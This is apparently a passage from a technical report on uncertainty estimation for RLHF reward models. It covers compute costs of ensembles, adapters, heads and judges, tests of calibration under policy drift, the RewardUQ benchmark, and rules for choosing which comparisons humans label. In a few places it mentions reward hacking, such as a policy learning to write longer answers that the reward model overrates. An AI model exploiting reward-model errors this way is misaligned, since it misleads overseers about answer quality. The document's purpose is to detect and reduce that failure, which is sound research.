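This section compares the estimators' compute using an example reward model with 8 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Each input is a prompt and one answer, 1,000 tokens in total. The training set has 62,000 comparisons, about as many as the main one in *RewardUQ*. Each comparison has two answers, so there are 124,000 inputs. The time estimates assume a GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100. Real speeds vary a lot, so the ratios between methods are more reliable than the times.

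### One reward model

A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so the model takes 16 GB. For each token, a forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition per weight:

2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ operations.

Attention between tokens adds at most 3% at this length. At the assumed speed, a pass takes 0.04 seconds. In *Think Twice* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model took a similar 0.03 GPU-seconds (0.015 seconds on two H100s).

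Training takes about three times as much compute per input as a forward pass alone, because the backward pass computes gradients for the activations as well as the weights. One pass through the 124,000 inputs takes 124,000 × 0.12 seconds, or 4.1 hours. Training also needs more memory, commonly 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer's 32-bit copies and running averages. For 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB before counting activations, so even one model has to be split across several 80 GB GPUs.

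### Whole models and adapters

Five full models take up 80 GB, which would leave no room for activations on an 80 GB GPU. Scoring each answer takes five forward passes, and training all five models takes 21 GPU-hours. Developers can train them one after another, so peak training memory is no higher than for one model.

LoRA adapters solve the storage problem. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) lists the dimensions of Llama 8B: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 14,336, and 8 key-value groups for 32 attention heads. An adapter of rank 16 adds 16 × (inputs + outputs) parameters to each matrix:

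| Matrices in each layer | Inputs + outputs | Adapter parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output (2) | 8,192 each | 262,144 |
| Key and value (2) | 5,120 each | 163,840 |
| Feed-forward (3) | 18,432 each | 884,736 |
| Total | | 1,310,720 |

Over 32 layers, that is 41.9 million parameters per adapter and 336 million for eight. They add 0.7 GB to the backbone's 16 GB.

The adapters save much less computation. Each one changes the activations from the first layer onwards, so eight adapters need eight full passes per answer, three more than five separate models. Freezing the backbone during training removes the weight gradients, which are about a third of the work, but the activation gradients still have to pass through every layer. Training eight adapters therefore takes 8 × 2.8 = 22 GPU-hours, slightly more than training the five full models.

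On a machine with four GPUs and 378 GB of GPU memory, *RewardUQ* tested small heads and Bayesian linear heads on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters. It stopped at 4 billion for LoRA ensembles and dropout because those methods needed too much computation.

Putting adapters only in the last few layers saves passes. With adapters in the last 8 of 32 layers, the members share the first 24, so eight members take 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.75 passes. However, the members can't disagree about anything those 24 layers discard.

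Parameter counts can also exaggerate how much memory and time a method saves. Samplawski and colleagues compared two ways of learning a distribution over LoRA weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their method added 912 parameters to ordinary LoRA, and the rival method added about 1.6 million. Theirs used 22.8 GB of peak training memory and trained in 1,050 seconds, compared with 23.5 GB and 1,064 seconds for the rival. The backbone and activations account for most of both totals, so the extra parameters hardly matter. Both methods used ten forward passes per prediction.

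### Small heads

A head with two 128-unit layers has

4,096 × 128 + 128 × 128 + 128 = 540,800 weights,

plus 257 biases. Twenty heads have 10.8 million parameters, or 22 MB in 16 bits. They need about 22 million operations per answer, roughly a millionth of the backbone's, because they process one embedding instead of 1,000 tokens. Twenty heads therefore cost essentially the same to run as one.

Epinets also add little computation here. In the image experiments in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, 1,000 draws of the index accounted for less than half of the network's total operations. A language model performs far more operations per input, so 1,000 draws would add about 0.005% to the 8-billion-parameter model's computation, assuming the epinet design from the BERT experiments and a prior network of the same size.

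The largest published version uses much bigger heads. Asghari and colleagues added 100 fixed prior networks with two 256-unit layers and 100 trained networks with two 1,024-unit layers to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper they cite for it, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives an embedding width of 3,584 and a total of 9.24 billion parameters. Including biases, the count is:

| | Parameters each | Total for 100 |
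|---|---|---|
| Prior networks | 983,809 | 98 million |
| Trained networks | 4,721,665 | 472 million |
| Both | | 571 million |

That is 6.2% of the base model, but Asghari and colleagues put the increase at "well under 5%" and don't show their calculation. If the trained networks also had 256-unit layers, the increase would be 2.1%, so one of the stated widths may be wrong, or their figure may refer to an earlier design.

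The discrepancy makes little practical difference. At 6.2%, the heads take 1.1 GB, and training their 472 million adjustable parameters takes about 7.6 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter. The heads add only 0.006% to the computation per answer.

### Covariance matrices and dropout masks

A last-layer Laplace approximation stores a 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix of 16.8 million numbers, which takes 67 MB at 32-bit precision. Computing the variance for one pair takes about 34 million operations. Building the matrix from all 62,000 comparisons takes 2.1 × 10¹² operations, fewer than the backbone needs to process a single answer. Most of the compute goes to producing the embeddings, which takes 1.4 GPU-hours for the whole training set. A Gaussian-process head with 4,096 random features needs a second matrix of the same size.

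Extending the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights requires an extra backward pass for each answer, which roughly doubles the computation. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. Samplawski and colleagues couldn't fit Laplace-LoRA for a 32-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB GPU, even with one example at a time and 8-bit weights, which would take only about 32 GB by themselves.

Dropout adds no parameters. With 20 masks, scoring an answer takes 0.8 seconds if dropout acts throughout the network, but only 0.04 seconds if it acts just before a scalar reward head.

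The dropout version in *RewardUQ* is less cheap than its position before the final layer suggests. It uses a DPO policy, whose final layer is a 4,096 × 128,000 matrix with 524 million weights, and the software has to apply that matrix to every token of the answer under every mask. For a 500-token answer and 20 masks, this takes

20 × 500 × 2 × 524 million ≈ 1.05 × 10¹³ operations,

or two thirds of another forward pass. The average reward also requires a pass through the reference policy.

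### Why written reasoning is slow

Suppose a generative judge of the same size reads 1,000 tokens and writes 900 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Writing takes 2 × 8 billion × 900 = 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, slightly fewer than reading. The judge therefore needs about twice as many operations as a scalar reward model, but a single judgment takes about 100 times as long.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that a GPU can process all the input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time. It loads each weight from memory once to process all 1,000 input tokens, but has to load all 16 GB of weights again for every output token. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second from its memory, so each output token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds and 900 take at least 4.3 seconds, with the arithmetic units idle for most of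 that time.

Batching helps because several judgments can share each load of the weights. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the GPU also has to read each judgment's own cache of intermediate results for the tokens so far. With the Llama dimensions above, the cache takes 131 kB per token, or 0.25 GB by the end of a judgment. For 64 judgments at once, the caches grow to 16 GB, as much as the weights. By this estimate, the batch takes about 10 seconds, including reading. That is 0.16 GPU-seconds per judgment, four times as much as a scalar score takes, and no verdict is ready until the 10 seconds are up.

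Published measurements also show a large gap:

- *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites a comparison in which 1,000 samples took 18.7 seconds with a scalar reward model and 92.5 seconds with a generative one.
- In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.62 seconds of judge time per response, and an 8-billion-parameter generative judge took 9.84 seconds. The judge had 4.7 times as many parameters, which explains part of the difference.
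- Xu and colleagues' reward model finished a benchmark in 107 seconds and their remote judge took 1,113, but the judge's limit of 200 requests a minute accounts for about 900 of those.

Output length has the largest effect on a judge's run time. When *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) forced two 8-billion-parameter judges to generate exactly 50 steps each, their run times differed by only 1.7%. The judge in *C2* (2026) also writes its own scoring criteria, which made it 2.3 to 2.4 times slower, in line with the extra tokens. Asking a judge for a confidence number after it has written its reasoning therefore adds very little run time. Ten independent samples require about ten times as many tokens as one, although a GPU can generate them in parallel in about 5 seconds.

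*Think Twice* argues that delay matters less when the training system scores answers in the background instead of waiting for each result. Delay also matters less when choosing comparisons for human raters, who may take minutes over each one. The number of judgments is a bigger problem. With 16 candidate answers to each of 64 prompts, a scalar model scores all 1,024 answers in 41 seconds. A judge that compares every pair of answers to the same prompt makes 7,680 judgments, which take about 20 minutes even in batches of 64.

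### Refitting after each batch of labels

Suppose raters label one pair for each of those 64 prompts. The new data contain 128 answers, far fewer than the 1,024 candidates the model had to score to choose them. Scoring therefore costs more than updating for the multi-pass methods:

| | Scoring 1,024 candidates | One update on 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 205 seconds | 77 seconds |
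| Eight adapters | 328 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Twenty heads on a frozen backbone | 41 seconds | Under 1 second |

The heads are quick to update because the software can reuse the embeddings from scoring. A last-layer Laplace approximation is just as quick while the backbone stays frozen. When the backbone changes, re-embedding all 124,000 training answers takes 83 minutes, which is far too long to repeat after every 64 labels. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by updating their heads only on the latest batch, but the heads' fit to older comparisons may gradually go out of date.

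### Backbones, labels and the final comparison

The table below leaves out two costs that can exceed anything in it. The first is training the backbone. Small heads and last-layer methods appear to need little compute partly because someone else has already trained the network to recognise good answers. *RewardUQ* got its best results with these methods from Skywork backbones tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. At 1,000 tokens per input, one pass through that many pairs would take an 8-billion-parameter model about 1,700 GPU-hours. Anyone can download the tuned backbones, but a developer with an unusual task may have to tune one from scratch. Adapters can also require this training, since Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the whole backbone before theirs worked well.

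The second cost is labels. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a human comparison costs $1. Training five full models takes about 15 more GPU-hours than training one tuned backbone with small heads, which adds $45, the price of 45 labels. With a budget of 5,000 labels, the heads cost more overall if their poorer estimates waste 1% of the budget. If developers retrain everything from scratch ten times, that threshold rises to 9%. So for choosing what to label, the quality of the estimate usually matters more than the price of computation, provided the method fits in memory and keeps up with the training loop. The price of computation matters more during reinforcement learning, where the reward model may score millions of answers that no person will label.

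In the table, "frozen" means the backbone is already tuned and doesn't change. Training means one pass through the 62,000 comparisons. Times per input assume one GPU. Scalar models need two inputs per comparison, while a judge takes both answers in a single input.

| Method | Stored weights and matrices | Training (GPU-hours) | Operations per input | Time per input | Update after 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
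| One model, no uncertainty estimate | 16 GB | 4.1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.04 s | 15 s |
| Five full models | 80 GB | 21 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 0.20 s | 77 s |
| Eight rank-16 adapters | 16.7 GB | 22 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.32 s | 82 s |
| Twenty small heads, frozen | 16.0 GB | 1.4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.04 s | Under 1 s |
| Last-layer Laplace or Gaussian-process head, frozen | 16.1 GB | 1.4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.04 s | Under 1 s |
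| Laplace over one adapter | 16.1 GB plus curvature factors | 5.5 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 0.08 s | 10 s, plus 2.8 hours to recompute the curvature |
| Dropout throughout, 20 masks | 16 GB | 4.1 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.80 s | 15 s |
| Dropout before a scalar head, frozen | 16 GB | 1.4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 0.04 s | Under 1 s |
| Judge, 900 written tokens | 16 GB | None | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 4.3 s | None |
| Judge, ten samples | 16 GB | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | About 5 s | None |

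## Testing the estimates when the policy's outputs change

An estimator that saves compute isn't worth using if its estimates become unreliable once reinforcement learning changes the policy. Most published tests can't detect this problem because they use a fixed set of answers. A developer can run a better test with several hundred new labels.

### A test on new answers

1. Before training the reward model, set aside about 1,000 familiar comparisons. Split the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets.
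2. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, have it write two answers to each of a fresh set of prompts. If there is no later policy yet, sample 64 answers per prompt from the current one and pair the highest-scoring answer with a random one.
3. Pick about 500 of the new pairs at random and have two raters label each.
4. On both the familiar and the new pairs, measure the calibration, the error rate at each level of uncertainty, and the number of confident errors.
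5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as the policy moves further from its starting point.

The random choice in step 3 is essential. A rule that requests labels for uncertain pairs collects almost no labels on confident ones, so it can't reveal confident errors. A developer who wants extra labels on uncertain pairs can label all of the most uncertain tenth and one in twenty of the rest, chosen at random, then count each label from the second group twenty times.

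A confident error is a pair on which the reward model picks the wrong winner despite low estimated uncertainty. Some confident errors are unavoidable because raters disagree. If 300 pairs have low uncertainty and the model gives its predicted winners an average probability of 0.95, raters should contradict it about 15 times. If they contradict it 45 times, about 30 of the errors need another explanation, such as the two answers having nearly equal embeddings.

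### Why the highest-scoring answers need their own test

Choosing the best of N answers depends almost entirely on the top of the reward model's score range. *Whether or Where?* (2026) quantifies this using the chosen answer's position u among all possible answers to the prompt, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest and has density N·u^(N−1). With N = 64, half of the choices come from the top 1.1% of answers. A random test set of 500 answers would contain only five or six from that range.

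Whether a larger N helps depends on how often the reward model makes large errors. Under the paper's assumptions, the chosen answers keep improving as N grows if the errors are Gaussian. Their quality levels off with Laplace errors, which are large more often, and falls back to that of a random answer with heavy-tailed errors. In tests on real reward models and tasks with checkable answers, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

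*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) shows that a wrong answer can get the highest score even when wrong answers score lower on average. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. A correct answer is more likely to score above 0 (84% against 50%), but a wrong answer is 17 times as likely to score above 4, so the highest-scoring answer in a large enough sample will usually be wrong.

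Best-of-64 sampling is still a mild test because it produces a KL divergence of at most 3.2, far less than reinforcement learning can produce. It is useful before reinforcement learning starts, but it can't replace a test on a later policy.

### Ranking errors and estimating their size

An estimator can rank errors well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a test set contains two groups of 50 pairs, and two estimators predict the chance of an error in each:

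| | Actual error rate | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Second group | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Both estimators rank the first group above the second, so they have the same AUROC. But B's predictions are ten times too low. An ensemble can also be well calibrated but rank errors poorly. Gleave and Irving's ensembles had well-calibrated average probabilities, but their variance had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the error.

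If raters always label the 20 most uncertain pairs, the estimates only need to rank the pairs well, so A and B would work equally well. If raters instead label every pair with an estimated error chance above 20%, the estimates also need the right scale. Raters would then label 50 pairs with A and none with B. Scale also matters for deciding when to pause reinforcement learning, because a ranking always has a top 20, however far the policy has drifted.

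Since uninformative predictions can have a low ECE, Agnihotri and Kapoor also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. On the answers their policy gave during training, the score was 0.077 for their judge and 0.106 for token probabilities from the same base model.

### Using two votes to isolate epistemic uncertainty

When the ranking is used to choose which pairs to label, it should rank highest the errors that more labels could fix. One vote per pair isn't enough to test this. When raters split evenly, even a perfect reward model mispredicts the vote half the time, so a method that ranks pairs by how close their preference probability is to 0.5 will seem to predict errors well, even though more labels wouldn't fix them.

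Two votes per pair solve the problem. Let p be the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A, q the true share of raters who do, and y₁ and y₂ two raters' votes, coded 1 for A and 0 for B. The product

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

then averages (q − p)², because the two raters' random variation is independent and cancels out. What remains is the reward model's own error.

When p = 0.5 and raters really are evenly split, the two votes agree half the time and the product averages 0. If 90% of raters instead prefer one answer, the votes agree 82% of the time and the product averages 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.16. These averages are the epistemic variances of the two comparisons in the first section's example.

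A developer can sort the new pairs into a few bands by estimated epistemic variance and compute the average product in each. The average should rise from band to band if the estimates rank the pairs well, and match the estimated variances if their scale is also right. With 100 pairs in a band, the standard error of the average is up to about 0.025 for predictions near 0.5, which is small enough to distinguish 0.16 from 0, but not 0.03 from 0.01.

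### The design of RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimators for reward models so far. It covers four methods:

| Method | Set-up | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 heads on a frozen backbone | 32 billion parameters |
| Bayesian linear head | Last-layer Laplace approximation on a frozen backbone | 32 billion |
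| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters of rank 16, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 masks on a DPO policy | 4 billion |

The backbones were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and reward-tuned Skywork models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The researchers trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (62,000), a Skywork set (77,000) and the set for the Tulu 3 8B model (273,000). They tested each method on RewardBench and averaged the results over its four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

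Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u for every answer, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. The researchers set β to 2 for small heads and dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. If both answers have the same u, a confident prediction requires a reward gap of more than 4u with small heads or dropout, but only more than u with the Bayesian head. Different values of β can be reasonable because the methods compute u differently, but they make it harder to tell whether a good result came from the method or from its β.

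The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) measures how far observed preference frequencies fall outside the probability bounds that these intervals imply. If the average upper bound in a bin is 0.70 and raters prefer the answer 75% of the time, the bin's error is 0.05. At 40%, the error is zero. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would give an EBCE of zero, so a low value is meaningful only if the intervals are reasonably narrow.

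### A worked example of the ranking score

To compare methods, *RewardUQ* combines accuracy and confidence in one ranking score. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of each that are confident. The score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

With α = 0, the metric compares the share of correct predictions that are confident with the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident wrong predictions, divided by the total. The researchers use α = 0.2.

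Suppose a method makes 60 confident correct predictions, 20 unconfident correct ones, 5 confident errors and 15 unconfident errors. Then T = 80 and F = 20, and the score is

60 / (80 + 4) − 5 / (20 + 16) = 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.58.

Sending the 35 unconfident pairs to raters would catch 15 of the 20 errors. A random choice of 35 would catch 7 on average.

The table compares this method with three alternatives:

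| | Confident correct | Unconfident correct | Confident wrong | Unconfident wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0.58 |
| Same model, wider intervals | 40 | 40 | 1 | 19 | 0.45 |
| Same model, no uncertainty | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| More accurate model, no uncertainty | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.62 |

The second row shows how much the score can depend on β. Wider intervals leave only one confident error, but the score falls because fewer correct predictions count as confident. In the last row, a more accurate model gets the highest score without any uncertainty estimate. The ranking score is therefore useful for choosing a complete reward model but can mislead when choosing an uncertainty estimator. A fairer comparison would adjust β until every method flags the same share of pairs, then count the errors among those pairs.

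### No method won throughout

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads beat it when trained on UltraFeedback. The backbone mattered more than the method. Both frozen-backbone methods improved greatly with a Skywork backbone, but with a general-purpose Qwen3 backbone they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the network's internal features.

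This is good evidence for starting with a reward-tuned backbone, which the researchers say most earlier studies did not do. Some of the gain comes from higher accuracy, which directly raises the ranking score. Skywork's 26 million preference pairs may also resemble RewardBench more than a new policy's answers do, so the advantage could be smaller on an unusual task.

Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident errors did not fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose. Small models were less confident, with most preference probabilities close to 0.5.

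Average calibration was fairly good, with ECE usually below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. However, the researchers had chosen each method's settings to keep these below 0.05 and 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, so calibration probably got worse on the less familiar benchmark. The clearest failure was in small heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply and the ranking score got worse. The researchers suspect overfitting. The bounds from small heads should therefore be tested again on a much larger backbone, even if the same heads worked well on a smaller one.

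### What RewardUQ leaves open

*RewardUQ* did not test ensembles of whole models, epinets with fixed priors or generative judges. It therefore can't show how close the methods that use less compute come to a full ensemble, or whether fixed priors would have prevented the small heads' failure at 32 billion parameters. The advantage of LoRA ensembles and dropout on general-purpose backbones may not hold above 4 billion parameters.

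The bigger gap is that RewardBench stays fixed while a real policy's outputs change during training. Training on UltraFeedback and testing on RewardBench involves some distribution shift, but nobody wrote the RewardBench answers to score well with these particular reward models. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce answers that do score well with them. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of policy training. That makes their results easier to interpret, but a developer still has to test the chosen method on the policy's own answers.

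### Calibration on slightly and very unfamiliar answers

An earlier experiment shows that calibration doesn't simply get worse as answers become less familiar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took an English reward model for summaries and translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. These are the averages over the three languages:

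| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts, which is worrying because RLHF changes the answers.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a moderate number of changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original summaries. But those heavily altered summaries were close to nonsense, and the original labels may no longer have applied. A drifting policy usually still writes fluent text, so its answers are probably more like the moderately altered ones. Testing an estimator only on garbled or far off-topic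 answers could make it look much safer than it is.

They tried to detect the translated text with an energy score, −log(e^r + e^r′), where r and r′ are the two rewards. Its AUROC was 73% for translated answers and 63% for translated prompts. This score is a doubtful choice for reward models because it depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

Outside reward modeling, Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical images in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. Ordinary fine-tuned models remained confident on the images they got wrong, while most Bayesian methods were much less confident. Temperature scaling did about as well as those Bayesian methods, although it can't detect noise. The paper's active-learning test ranked the methods differently from its calibration tests. For instance, BLoB, which learns a Gaussian distribution over LoRA weights, did better than dropout in the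 calibration tests but about as well at choosing which examples to label. A calibration benchmark is therefore a weak guide to which estimator will most reduce the number of labels needed.

### A reward model that predicts quantiles

Pan and colleagues take a different approach, with a reward model that learns from ratings of individual answers and predicts a range for each one. The method works as follows:

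1. The head outputs K + 1 quantiles of the rating. With K = 10, each gap between neighbouring quantiles should contain the true rating 10% of the time.
2. Training penalizes errors unequally. For the 0.9 quantile, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.
3. The researchers hold out 20% of the training data for calibration. For each held-out answer and each number m, they find the narrowest block of m neighbouring gaps. The answer's score is the smallest m whose block contains its actual rating.
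4. They sort these scores and take the one that covers 90% of the held-out answers. With 1,000 answers, this is the 901st smallest.
5. For a new answer, the median quantile is the reward, and the width of the narrowest block with that many gaps is the uncertainty.

Steps 3 and 4 are a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee that intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds only if the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

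The researchers compared the method with 13 alternatives in the test mentioned in the discussion of dropout. The table gives R² on the half of the answers that each method was least uncertain about:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
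| Packed ensemble (small networks combined into one) | 0.462 | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| CLEAR, another conformal method | 0.521 | 0.770 | 0.940 |
| Quantile method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The quantile method also had the lowest squared and absolute errors on all three datasets. But each method makes its own rating predictions as well as uncertainty estimates, so the quantile method may have done best because its median is a better prediction. Checking this would require its score on a random half of the answers.

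The width of the interval is also the wrong quantity for choosing which answers to label, because it mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. If well-informed raters score an answer anywhere from 1 to 5, the correct interval is wide, and more labels won't make it narrower.

Pan and colleagues instead intend it to reduce the influence of unreliable rewards during reinforcement learning. They convert the width into a noise variance and give noisier answers less weight. For example, an answer whose noise variance is three times the variance of the true rewards keeps a quarter of its usual weight. They divide the full width by 1.645 to get the noise's standard deviation, but a 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. This makes the noise variance four times too large, so the method discounts rewards more than intended.

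The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments only measure how well the model predicts ratings on each dataset's own test set. The researchers leave wider tests with reinforcement learning to future work and warn that a severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

### Why recalibration on old answers can fail

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 2 points higher than another, which implies a preference probability of 0.88. On old comparisons with that gap, raters chose the higher-scoring answer only 80% of the time. Dividing all rewards by 1.44 corrects the probability to 0.80. Later, the policy learns to write longer answers that the reward model overrates. For new comparisons with the same 2-point gap, the corrected probability is still 0.80, but raters choose the higher-scoring answer only 60% of the time.

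Refitting on the new answers would change the divisor to 4.9, but that would lower the probability for the old kind of pair to 0.60 as well, so no single divisor works for both kinds. If raters chose the higher-scoring answer less than half the time, no rescaling would help, because it can't change which answer is predicted to win.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this failure in models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling on clear images barely changed one model's ECE on heavily clouded images, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it. Ensembles helped somewhat but remained badly miscalibrated. A Gaussian-process head roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, which suggests that distance from the training data is a useful signal under this kind of shift. However, clouds make an image look obviously different from the training images, and a policy's new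 mistakes may not make its outputs look so different from the reward model's training data.

Conformal intervals have the same weakness. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives a lower bound on how often they contain the true value:

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ TVᵢ.

Here α is the intended miss rate, wᵢ is the weight of calibration example i, and TVᵢ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With α = 0.1, weights that add up to about 1 and a distance of 0.2 for every example, the guarantee falls from 90% to 50%, and at a distance of 0.45 it falls to zero. This is a worst case, so actual coverage may be much higher. The formula also suggests that giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current policy's answers would partly restore the guarantee.

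If the policy is fixed, picking the best of 64 answers doesn't change how good an answer with a given score is likely to be. A calibration curve can still be wrong at high scores, but only because random samples contain so few answers there, and labeling more of them fixes this. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and therefore which answers receive a given score, so even a curve based on unlimited data from the old policy can become wrong.

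*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that the errors of process reward models also depend on the policy. These models estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, and they overestimated it, especially for weaker policies, which are less likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. Standard calibration methods did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems, but the paper's fine-tuning method removed most of the bias across several models and datasets, so recalibration can sometimes carry over to new data. Preferences between two finished answers should be less sensitive to this problem because they don't depend on which policy wrote the answers.

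The safest approach is to refit the correction in each round on half of the new random labels and test it on the other half. Testing on the same labels would make the correction look better than it is. Since thresholds and scaling are effectively part of the reward model, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends storing them with the matching model version. If the refitted correction makes the estimates much worse on familiar comparisons, the reward model itself needs retraining on the new answers.

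## Using the estimate to decide which comparisons people label

To save labels with an uncertainty estimate, a developer needs a rule for choosing which pairs of answers to send to raters. One common rule is to send every pair whose estimated uncertainty is above a set threshold. Another is to rank a pool of pairs by estimated uncertainty and send a fixed number, such as the top 500, however high or low their estimates are.

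### Thresholds and fixed budgets

A threshold suits a steady stream of answers, because the software can decide whether to request a label for each pair as it arrives. Requests increase when the policy starts writing unfamiliar answers and decrease once the reward model has learned about them. But the number of requests is hard to predict. When Xu and colleagues used a threshold to send pairs to a stronger judge, lowering it from 1.45 to 1.30 raised the share of benchmark pairs they sent from 1.9% to 42.5%.

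A fixed budget has a known cost and needs only a good ranking. But the cost is the same whether the policy has barely changed or drifted far that week, and some of the top 500 may be pairs the reward model already predicts well.

A sensible compromise is to derive the threshold from the budget and reset it every round.

### Setting a threshold from a labeling budget

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 pairs a week and raters can label 500. The developer reserves 100 labels for random pairs, which leaves 400 for uncertain ones, and then counts how many of last week's pairs had a high variance in preference probability:

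| Variance above | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.08 | 210 |
| 0.06 | 400 |
| 0.04 | 1,150 |

The threshold is therefore 0.06. If 700 pairs exceed it the following week, the policy has probably moved towards unfamiliar answers. Labeling the first 400 to arrive would miss everything from the end of the week, so it is better to hold all 700 and label the 400 with the highest estimated uncertainty, or to raise the threshold as soon as it is clear that too many pairs will exceed it. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold automatically to keep the number of requests within a limit.

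The other 100 labels go to pairs drawn at random from the 9,600 or so below the threshold. Suppose the reward model gives its predicted winners in this group an average probability of 0.90. Raters should then contradict about 10 of the 100 predictions, with a standard error of 3. If they contradict 19, the 9 extra contradictions suggest that roughly 9% of the group, or 860 pairs, are probably confident errors that the estimator failed to flag. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 100 to 1,600, but even the low end means that the estimator misses some errors. With only 25 random labels, the excess would have to reach 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, compared with 6 points for 100 labels.

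Developers have to set the threshold using the current policy's answers. At a threshold of 1.35, Xu and colleagues' software sent 24.1% of the pairs in one benchmark to the judge, but only 6.6% of the pairs that their policy produced during reinforcement learning. A developer who had set the threshold on the benchmark would have used only about a quarter of the planned calls to the judge.

### Avoiding near-duplicates

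The highest-ranked pairs are often very similar to each other. If a reward model has high uncertainty about whether raters prefer tables to prose, every pair that contrasts the two will rank high, although labeling a few would remove the uncertainty about most of them.

Under the last-layer Laplace formula, the benefit of labeling more pairs of the same type shrinks quickly. For an evenly matched type of pair with a variance of 1 and λ = 1, the first label lowers the variance by 0.20, to 0.80, while the twentieth lowers it by only 0.007.

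With this estimator, the software can choose one pair, update the matrix H as if a rater had already labeled it, rank the remaining pairs again, and repeat. With other estimators, a simple precaution is to allow only one pair per prompt and limit the number per topic.

### Choosing two answers to the same prompt

Most published experiments ask about every prompt and use uncertainty only to choose which two answers the rater sees. The choice of rule matters a great deal here. Suppose a reward model scores four answers as follows, where the range is one standard deviation either side of the reward:

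| Answer | Reward | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

Four rules choose three different pairs:

| Rule | Pair |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap in predicted reward | A and B |
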